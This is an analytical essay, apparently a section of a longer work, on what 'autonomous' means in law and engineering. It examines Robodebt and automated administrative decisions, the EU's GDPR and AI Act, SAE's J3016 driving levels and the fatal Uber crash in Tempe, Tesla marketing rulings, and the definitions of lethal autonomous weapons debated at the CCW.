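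On the selection account of autonomy, the program also made no choice. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of its business rules as "extremely rigid". Only people could change those rules. Johnson and Verdicchio's share-buying agent at least compares several companies before it acts, but the debt program had only one response to an unexplained discrepancy, which its designers had chosen before the first letter went out.

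So people made the important decision once, for everybody, when they chose to accept an averaged tax figure as proof of a debt. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computers to make decisions, but still treats those decisions as the head's own. Recipients therefore know whom to challenge, even though the head has never seen their files.

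Without such a provision, it can be unclear whether a computer's output is a decision. The Federal Court of Australia considered this question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer keyed information into a computer template, which produced a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as including interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later maintained that it had not yet decided about the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of it.

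All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But two ruled against Pintarich, holding that a decision of this kind requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, because he mistakenly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a mismatch between letter and intention was unlikely to happen often.

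Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that the expectation of a human mental process might soon be "an artefact of the past", since departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the officer's action fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the outside world would understand the result as a decision. Kerr argued that the office could not have disowned a mistyped letter that the officer had dictated and then signed without checking, and that using a template should make no difference. Sam Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018.

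Kerr's test is better suited to automated government, because a member of the public can read a letter but cannot know what an officer was thinking. *Pintarich* is only a partial guide to Robodebt. The template produced a promise the officer had not intended, whereas Robodebt's notices did what its designers wanted. Pintarich also wanted to hold the government to its letter, while people who received Robodebt notices wanted to contest them. A ruling that no decision existed could have helped them resist the debt but made it harder to use a tribunal that reviews decisions.

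### Two European tests

European law did not apply to Robodebt, but two EU laws would treat the same program differently because one applies to automated decisions and the other to artificial intelligence.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Chesterman traces this kind of rule to a French law of 1978, before most of the technology now associated with it existed. Article 22 applies whether the program learns or follows fixed rules.

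Robodebt's online phase closely fits Article 22 because a demand for repayment has legal effects and no person meaningfully intervened. The article allows such decisions if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. A government would have relied on the last exception, but a law authorising automated decisions would not have made averaging a valid way to establish a debt.

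An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay, and a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By similar reasoning, Article 22 would still apply to the scheme if an officer routinely accepted the computed debts. However, a court would have to extend the ruling to cover this, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list when automated decisions are allowed, but kept the condition that the decision be based solely on automated processing.

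The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The definition has applied since February 2025, when the Commission also published non-binding guidelines on it.

Robodebt would meet the Act's autonomy condition, because the explanatory text requires only some independence from human involvement, which is far less than selecting among courses of action. The inference condition is the obstacle to covering Robodebt, because the same text excludes systems that execute operations automatically under rules defined solely by people, and the guidelines exclude basic data processing.

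Robodebt does not meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The Act requires a system to infer from its input how to produce its output, and a program that divides by a given number of fortnights does not do this. The guidelines do count some older expert systems, which reason from knowledge that people have encoded, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission describes recipients as having to rebut an "inference" that they had under-reported. But the officials who designed the scheme had drawn that inference in advance. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* also concluded that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system".

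The AI Act lists public authorities' use of AI to reclaim benefits as high-risk, and reclaiming benefits was Robodebt's purpose. Oddly, a learning system that estimated each person's fortnightly income from employment patterns could fall under those rules even if it made fewer mistakes than Robodebt, while Robodebt's cruder program probably would not. A definition in Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, from a Senate committee's report, avoids this gap by covering computer systems that automate all or part of an administrative decision, including those that only recommend a result to an official.

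### Which objection applies

Chesterman separates three objections to letting machines make decisions. The practical objection is about managing risk, and his main example is the driverless car. The moral objection, which he discusses using the example of autonomous weapons, is that machines should not make certain decisions at all, however well they perform. The legitimacy objection is about public authorities, which must reach decisions properly as well as efficiently.

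The practical objection explains some of Robodebt's failures. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and counted earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. DHS had not tested the screens with users before launch. Even if engineers had fixed all these faults, the program would still have used averages where the law required actual fortnightly income.

The moral objection is weaker here. Few people would object to a computer that subtracted one correct figure from another and sent a bill, as long as someone could correct mistakes. Robodebt seriously harmed recipients, but not because it gave a machine a kind of judgement that only people should exercise.

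Legitimacy is the objection that fits Robodebt, which Chesterman uses as an example of rules that do not match their legal basis. He describes the rules as incomplete transcriptions of complicated law and reports that about one in five people received incorrect notices. Calling the rules incomplete understates the problem, because averaging replaced the legal test with a different one. The 2015 manual version had the same defect, so adding a person would not have made the process legitimate unless that person had also sought better evidence.

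The right to challenge an automated decision before a human, which Chesterman treats as an important safeguard, would not have been enough either. Recipients could already appeal to a tribunal, but the Royal Commission found that neither the tribunal nor the other institutional checks had hindered the scheme. It recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance rulings on social security, and that the Department of Social Services bring significant rulings to its head's attention. Otherwise, an official could cancel one person's debt and keep applying the rule that produced it to everyone else.

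## Self-driving cars and the word "autonomous"

Robodebt applied one fixed rule to every case, whereas a self-driving car has to choose its actions on streets that its designers could not fully describe beforehand. Yet the best-known standard for such cars, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, rejects the word "autonomous". SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, wrote the standard with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). J3016 sorts "driving automation" into six levels, from 0 to 5.

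### How J3016 divides driving

The *dynamic driving task* is what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It includes deciding whether to overtake a lorry, but not deciding where to go or when to leave.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the car was built for, such as slow motorway traffic in fair weather. The *fallback* is the response when equipment fails or the car is about to leave that domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", which is a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

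The levels follow from who does each part:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
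| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both. A Level 5 system's operating conditions are "unlimited", which means it can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive, so a Level 5 car may still pull over and wait out a blizzard.

A system must act continuously to be classified above Level 0. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify because it intervenes only briefly and leaves the driver's job unchanged. A car with a system like the F-16's Auto-GCAS would likewise be at Level 0, even though the system takes full control while it acts.

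At Level 3, the person may stop watching the road but must take over when the system requests it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. Those seconds are the response deadline in the inequality from Rødseth and colleagues. J3016 gives no figure for the other side of the inequality, the longest time a person might need to respond.

The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. SAE International states that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. If the person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car falls asleep, the car stays at Level 3 and that person is still formally the fallback.

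SAE International's page still lists the April 2021 edition, and ISO has not replaced its corresponding version either. A successor has been in preparation since August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute.

### Three reasons for rejecting the word

SAE International's first objection is that the meaning of "autonomous" has changed. In robotics it meant having the ability and authority to make decisions independently. People then began using it for everything a system does, so it came to mean the same as "automated". Some now use it only for Level 5, others for every level, and some US state laws use it for roughly Level 3 and above.

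The second objection is that the word obscures a car's dependence on others. If a car relies on communication or cooperation with others for important functions, such as collecting data, J3016 would call it "cooperative" instead. One example in J3016 is a driverless car that stops because something in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car does all the driving, but it would have stayed stopped without the assistant.

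This dependence is now common enough that in August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme affiliated with SAE, published recommendations on how to train, test and retrain remote assistants for Level 4 and 5 vehicles. The recommendations also cover the assistants' well-being and the design of their screens (AVSC, 2026).

Third, autonomy in law means self-government, and even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands.

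The first two objections are good reasons to keep the word "autonomous" out of a standard. The third is weaker because it applies only to the claim that the car sets its own purposes, which hardly anyone makes. A machine that relies on outside help can still select among courses of action, just as a human taxi driver who relies on a dispatcher and traffic lights still picks the lane.

*Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of an Australian robotics roadmap, reports SAE's reasons for avoiding the word "autonomous" but keeps using it. The chapter uses "autonomous" for systems that operate independently or semi-independently under significant uncertainty, and "automation" for a predefined task in surroundings with little uncertainty. J3016's levels don't capture that difference. A shuttle on an enclosed airport track can be Level 4 because it needs no driver and handles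 its own fallback. SAE International points out that such shuttles have existed for decades and that a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather is technically much harder to build.

### Criticism of the levels

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, doubt that levels are much use for safety. They would rather analyse risk directly, by examining which functions the person performs and which the machine performs. They think cars that share control with a driver, "around SAE level 2+/3", may be more dangerous than cars at Level 4 or 5, because people find it hard to supervise a machine and to take over from it.

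SAE would reject part of that wording. In an interview in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), one of the people behind J3016 insisted that there is no "Level 2-Plus" and told critics that the standard is a convention that could have been different but is at least comprehensive and coherent. J3016 also states that a higher level is not better or more sophisticated. Unlike Sheridan's ten levels, its numbers are only names for ways of dividing the work.

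That is a fair defence of the definitions, but people will still read "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full" as a ranking when they see them next to rising numbers. The larger problem for a safety analyst is that a level describes how the manufacturer intends the driver and the car to divide the work. The actual division was very different on the night of the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car.

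### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reported in November 2019.

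The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then travelling at about 44 miles an hour and was roughly 110 metres away. Uber's system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, at which a car needs about 28 metres to stop from that speed. The detection therefore came early enough. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the system's own data:

| Seconds before impact | What the system registered or did |
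|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects an object, which the system classifies as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Classified as an unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 | Classified as a vehicle again |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Classified as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
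| 1.2 | Classified as a bicycle in the car's path; the system recognises an emergency and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; a warning sounds and the car begins to slow |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Reclassifying her caused further errors, because the program predicted an object's path from its earlier positions but discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. As a result, it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as stationary, or as moving along a lane.

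Uber had added the one-second delay because the system raised many false alarms, and braking hard for each one would have been dangerous. During that second, the system withheld its emergency response while it checked the hazard and searched for another path, or until the operator acted. If braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the system sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. The operator had to take any further action.

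Auto-GCAS also waits before it acts, but only while a recovery is still possible, whereas Uber's system waited a fixed second regardless of how much time was left. The car was about 23 metres from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. If the brakes had acted at full strength then, it would have hit her at roughly 15 miles an hour instead of 39, and she would have had a much better chance of surviving.

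The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system. Uber switched this off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other and the car had no way to decide between conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, varying Herzberg's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of them and struck her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the results suggest that Uber had disabled a working safety function and relied on a human operator instead.

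That person was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of operators and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

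Uber was developing a car to carry passengers without a driver, which would be Level 4. Under J3016, a test car keeps the level of the finished design, even if someone has to supervise it on the road. But the operator in Tempe had the duties of a Level 2 driver, who must watch everything and intervene immediately. An analyst could have learned from the label "Level 4" what Uber hoped to build, but not that the last protection for a pedestrian was one employee's attention.

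### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why that protection was weak. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mainly about industrial plants, she observed that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. One of these tasks is watching the machine in case it fails.

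People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. As the machine improves, less happens, so it becomes harder to keep watching. Skills also fade without practice, so the person becomes less able to take over, yet has to do so just when something unusual is happening.

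An alarm would spare the person from watching, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm failed. In Tempe the alarm worked, but the program that had produced the wrong assessment of the situation also controlled when the alarm sounded, and it sounded a fifth of a second before the impact.

A company that employs many operators for thousands of quiet hours should expect some of them to stop watching, whether through the slow decline in attention that Bainbridge described or through misconduct, as in this case, where the operator was watching television at the wheel. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least lessen the impact, but it also criticised Uber for lacking adequate measures against "automation complacency". A second operator or regular checks of the recordings would have made the lapse less likely, and the car's factory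 automatic braking might have made the crash survivable.

### When a name breaks the law

Uber's operator knew that her job was to watch, but people who buy a car learn what to expect partly from the names of its features. Tesla has sold driver-assistance packages as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" although both required constant supervision, which made them Level 2.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising in July 2022. Tesla had described its system on its website as designed for trips that required no action from the person in the driver's seat. Tesla pointed to its warnings that drivers must stay attentive. A state law in force since 2023 forbids makers and dealers to name or market a partial driving automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous.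 The legality of such marketing in California therefore depends partly on the meaning of "autonomous", a word that SAE considers too vague for engineers.

In December 2025 the California DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had been deceptive. The judge held that "Autopilot" exploited an ambiguity and that "Full Self-Driving Capability" was simply false. She proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension of sales. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, so it would not suspend the licences. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". In February it also went to court to overturn the false advertising finding.

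The name "Autopilot" is ambiguous. An aircraft's autopilot also needs supervision, so a pilot would not take the name to mean that a car can drive unsupervised. But most car buyers are not pilots, and the finding was based on what those buyers would understand the name to mean.

Unlike SAE, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines the word. A vehicle "travels autonomously" if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. This seems compatible with a remote assistant who waits for requests, but not with a remote supervisor who is ready to brake. To count as self-driving, a vehicle needs a feature that its designers intended for autonomous travel and that can do it safely and legally. A car that needs monitoring to be safe therefore does not qualify merely because its driver has stopped looking.

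The Act lets the government reserve words for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving. Using a reserved word for any other vehicle will be an offence, and so will marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. The government consulted in 2025 on which words to reserve. It plans to launch the full scheme in the second half of 2027, and pilot passenger services could start from spring 2026.

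Both laws deal with what drivers believe, which is a cause of crashes. Neither would have helped Herzberg, because nobody had sold that car to anyone.

### Open surroundings and incomplete goals

McDermid and colleagues narrow the word "autonomous" in a way that helps an analyst. They start with systems that can operate independently of human control, such as the Docklands Light Railway in London, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the trains. The newer systems that concern them differ because they work in surroundings that are complex, changing or only partly observable, and have objectives that people can state only partly or implicitly.

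The York group's example of an incomplete goal is driving from York to London. A person given that instruction uses a general understanding of the world to fill in the details on the way, such as making room for an ambulance or slowing beside a child with a ball. A machine lacks that understanding, so its developers have to supply the details. Machine learning makes it harder to check that they have, because developers train the system on examples instead of stating directly what it should do.

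The group describes an autonomous system as one that senses, understands, decides and acts in a cycle. For instance, a barometer senses air pressure, and a program can derive altitude from it. The system's model of the world consists of what it senses and what it derives. The safety analysis then covers two separate questions: how the model could be wrong in a way that leads to a dangerous decision, and which decisions would be dangerous even if the model were perfect.

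The Tempe crash involved both kinds of failure. The unstable classifications and the discarded history were errors in the model. The fixed delay and the rule against braking hard once a collision was unavoidable were errors in deciding. If Uber had repaired only the classifier, the car would still have delayed its response by one second the next time someone stepped out suddenly, even if it classified the person correctly.

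For the system as a whole, the York method has eight phases, which developers repeat as the design changes:

1. Define the operating conditions and justify the definition.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios within them.
3. Set out how the system will stay safe, in normal operation and when something goes wrong.
4. Turn this into safety requirements.
5. Show that the design meets them, down to the parts that use machine learning.
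6. Work upwards from possible failures, including misclassified or undetected objects.
7. Plan for what happens outside the intended conditions.
8. Test and verify, partly in simulation.

The result is a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. The place matters because the same humanoid robot presents different hazards in a factory and in a retirement home.

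As McDermid and colleagues say, much of this is ordinary safety engineering. An analyst still looks for single failures that can cause an accident, as at Boeing. The 1983 fault tree for the Therac-25 was badly flawed, but the machine had only two modes and three turntable positions. An analyst can't list everything a car might encounter on a street, so the York group works from scenarios, and someone has to argue that the scenarios are sufficient. Uber's designers had not provided for a person crossing away from the crosswalk, which is an easy scenario to think of, and nobody can prove that a set of scenarios includes the harder ones.

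The method also does not specify how much evidence is enough, as its developers acknowledge. They have more experience with their procedure for machine-learning components than with the eight phases for whole systems. An independent team has applied the component procedure to an emergency braking system for pedestrians.

The seventh phase exists because the scenarios will be incomplete and there may be nobody to hand control to. For a car, the usual plan is to pull over and stop, which still requires the system to interpret its surroundings correctly. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. According to an engineering review that Cruise commissioned, the taxi's system then misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was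 programmed to pull over. The taxi pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about six metres.

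## Land mines, drones and the definition of an autonomous weapon

The definition of "autonomous" affects how a carmaker may advertise a car and how people drive it. For weapons, it would determine which ones a treaty restricts. States have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 parties that covers arms such as incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and mines. In September 2026 a group of experts from those states agreed on a characterisation of "lethal autonomous weapons systems". In November the states gave the group two more years to develop an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

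Four weapons show where the definitions differ: a contact mine, a gun that defends a ship against missiles, a munition that circles until it detects a radar, and a remotely piloted drone that uses AI to navigate. The mine is the hardest to classify because it kills without anyone firing it and without computing anything.

### Three definitions

The US Department of Defense regulates its own weapons through Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the current definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes systems that a person supervises and can override.

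Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 edition changed the 2012 edition's "human operator" to "operator". The change makes no practical difference because, as the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) points out, the directive defines an operator as a person. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a new edition, so the 2023 wording still seems to apply.

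In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, described an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates or launches it, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The person therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

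The UN expert group worked from successive drafts by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) quotes the June 2026 draft, which describes weapons combined with "functionally integrated technological components" that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. The group revised this wording before adopting it. According to a machine-made UN transcript of the final session, the chair said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterisation.

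| Type of clause | US directive (2023) | ICRC | UN group (June 2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Selects and engages targets | Selects targets and applies force to them | Identifies, selects and engages a target |
| Human intervention | None needed from an operator after activation, though one may supervise | None after a person activates or launches it | None from a human operating the system |
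| Technology | A weapon system | Sensors and a target profile | Weapons with "technological components" |

None of the three requires artificial intelligence, or even a computer. In another United Nations transcript, Nigeria's delegate praised the UN wording for this reason, calling it "technologically neutral". The verbs caused more trouble. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that in September 2025 delegations were still discussing how to describe a weapon's critical functions, using wording the ICRC had suggested.

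### What a mine selects

A simple contact mine has a plate that sets off a detonator when something heavy enough presses it down. The person who buried it may have left years before. The mine automates part of a sentry's job, but like Watt's governor it does so through the physical properties of its parts, without calculating.

The selection account of autonomy concerns selection among courses of action. A land mine is not autonomous on this account, because it can only explode. The weapon definitions concern selection among targets. A mine selects targets in the limited sense that it determines which passer-by dies, although it compares nothing and no person makes that choice.

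The idea of a target profile makes it easier to treat this as selection. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from a British group that works on weapons law, defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a sensor-based weapon applies force. If an anti-vehicle mine explodes under any load above 150 kilograms, then a tank, an ambulance and a school bus all fit its target profile.

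The ICRC's description covers the mine, because its plate is a crude sensor and its weight threshold is a crude profile. The ICRC has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

Read literally, the US definition could also cover the mine, since no operator intervenes after someone arms it. But the directive's scope clause exempts mines from the policy, so the Pentagon doesn't have to decide whether a mine selects its targets. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

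It is debatable whether the UN wording covers the mine. "Identify" seems to require more than reacting to weight, which would exclude it. But the chair said that the characterisation includes any system with the stated capability, regardless of what it was designed for, and a fuze could easily be a "technological component".

States could still settle the matter with an exemption. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Mines would be an obvious candidate, because the CCW already has a protocol on them.

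Suppose an engineer adds a microphone and a processor to the anti-vehicle mine, so that it explodes only if the load is heavy and the engine sounds like a tank's. The new mine is less likely to kill the children on the bus. It also fits the UN wording better, because it identifies its target in a way the old one did not. If the treaty covered only the new mine, an army could avoid the rules by keeping the cruder one. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, since it probably leaves out Robodebt's crude program.

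### The gun, the radar-seeker and the piloted drone

A ship's close-in defence gun uses radar to detect and track an incoming missile, and a computer to aim and fire. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the radar detects it 6 kilometres away, the crew has 20 seconds to stop it. Approving each shot could use up much of that time, so the crew can switch the gun to automatic and watch.

This kind of automation grew out of older air-defence systems. The US think tank CNAS (2021) describes a network from the late 1950s that tracked aircraft by radar and showed operators which defences were in range. Later versions could send updated information directly to the weapons.

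All three definitions cover the gun in automatic mode. It is disputed whether supervision should make a difference. *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), a critical study of military automation, uses the term "lethal autonomous weapons" for weapons whose automation precludes "deliberative human intervention". The gun might fall outside that definition if its crew can stop it, although 20 seconds gives them little time to deliberate.

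The US includes supervised weapons in its definition but applies looser rules to them. The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense directive allowed them to protect crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they did not select people as targets. Under the 2023 edition, supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles also need no senior review if they target only equipment, Breaking Defense reports.

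A radar-seeking munition such as Israel's Harpy flies over an area until it detects a signal of a type stored in its memory, then dives onto the source. A person chooses the area and the type of radar, and the munition determines which radar to hit. All three definitions cover it when people use it this way.

The classification is less certain if a commander has already located the three radars of one battery and sends the munition against them. Under the US directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it can engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says it is unclear how the Pentagon interprets "discrete group of potential targets", the phrase for such a group.

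Before the text was adopted, the UN chair said that a similar phrase, "specific group of targets", meant a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined themselves, such as a particular formation. With a class of targets, the weapon still determines which members to strike. This suggests that an attack on one known battery could fall outside the characterisation. But the chair also treated a weapon's capability as decisive, and a munition that can hunt for any radar of a given type still has that capability when someone uses it against three known radars.

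The distinction also matters under existing law. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, forbids attacks not directed at a specific military objective. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports disagreement over whether a class of targets is specific enough.

The piloted drone is outside all three definitions as long as a person picks each target and fires. Its AI only steers it to the target. The University of Queensland's introductory *Autonomy* treats autonomy as specific to each task, so autonomous navigation does not make a drone's targeting autonomous. At the UN talks, Turkey put on record its view that the text does not rule out autonomous navigation within limits a person has authorised.

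A software change could make the drone an autonomous weapon under these definitions. Armies have a reason to make that change, because an enemy can otherwise stop the attack by jamming the radio link. The 2012 US directive addressed this problem by requiring designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost its link would engage only targets that a person had already selected.

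Suppose a drone's manufacturer installs software that can select targets, but the army keeps it switched off. On the UN chair's reading, the drone would probably be a lethal autonomous weapon, because it is capable of attacking without a person. Just Security reads the US definition as covering weapons that are both able *and authorised* to do so, which would exclude the drone until someone authorised it. A test based on capability alone is safer for a treaty, because a commander can change what a drone is authorised to do in the middle of a battle.

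### Does autonomy require reasoning?

Some researchers reject definitions based only on function. Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows clear, repeatable rules using unambiguous sensor data, while an autonomous system takes in data about an unstructured world, generates alternatives and makes decisions under uncertainty.

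This test gives quite different results for the four weapons:

| Weapon | US directive | ICRC | UN group | Cummings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine | Exempt by name | Covered | Open to argument | Automated |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Covered | Covered | Covered | Probably automated |
| Munition seeking any radar of a given type | Covered | Covered | Covered | Probably automated |
| Piloted drone with AI navigation | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Possibly autonomous in navigation, but not in targeting |

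The gun and the munition fire according to fixed criteria, such as a missile's speed and direction or the pattern of a radar signal, but their sensor data can be noisy, so they are only "probably" automated. The drone may be the only one of the four that reasons under uncertainty, and it does so in a non-lethal task.

Cummings' distinction is useful to engineers. An analyst can state exactly what sets off a contact mine and can test its pressure plate. If a weapon recognises soldiers in camera images, nobody can list every scene it may misread, as Uber's engineers found with pedestrians. A treaty based on this distinction would also focus on the newest hazards and leave mines to the law that already governs them.

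But the person who buries a mine can know what triggers it without knowing who will set it off. A mine that fires at 150 kilograms could be set off by a tank or a bus. A government could also argue that its weapon merely follows rules, and an inspector would need access to the software to check. The functional definitions are therefore better for a treaty about who chooses the target, even though they place land mines close to weapons that use image recognition. Cummings' test is more useful for finding out how each weapon is likely to go wrong.

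### What a ban would cover

If a treaty banned everything within the ICRC's description, navies would have to stop using their defence guns in automatic mode. A ban limited to weapons that reason under uncertainty would probably not cover the mine, the gun or the radar-seeker. The ICRC avoids this choice by combining a broad description with narrower prohibitions.

In August 2026, ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the draft's characterisation as "workable and principled" but asked for two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which neither the US nor Russia has joined.

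The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is protected, but can look much like one who is still fighting. The ICRC also warns that if states develop such weapons, police might use them and armed groups or criminals might acquire them.

Its other proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but a weapon launched during that time might strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

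Under these two rules, the ship's gun could remain in use if it attacked only missiles, and the radar-seeker could remain in use if it attacked only military radars. If the instrument covered mines, it would ban anti-personnel mines. It would also ban the anti-vehicle mine with the weight threshold, because the mine's user cannot confine it to military vehicles.

The UN drafts rely more on conditions of use. The December 2025 version would have states limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. States would also ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time, or that it could disable or destroy itself. A mine without a self-destruct mechanism can stay active after the war ends, whereas a ship's crew can switch off its gun. These limits resemble the operating conditions of a driverless car, but they also restrict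 a weapon that works perfectly.

### The agreements of September and November 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September, after meeting for 30 days over three years. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that some states, including Russia and the US, insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to design and development, or to ethical considerations. It applies only international humanitarian law, whereas the draft had included all international law.

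The group also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. This is probably the largest loss for a safety analyst. The ICRC had called the requirements on testing, predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control, because people cannot control a weapon if they do not know what it will do.

The report still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. The text is non-binding. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* says the United States had sought flexibility in the text, including on human judgement.

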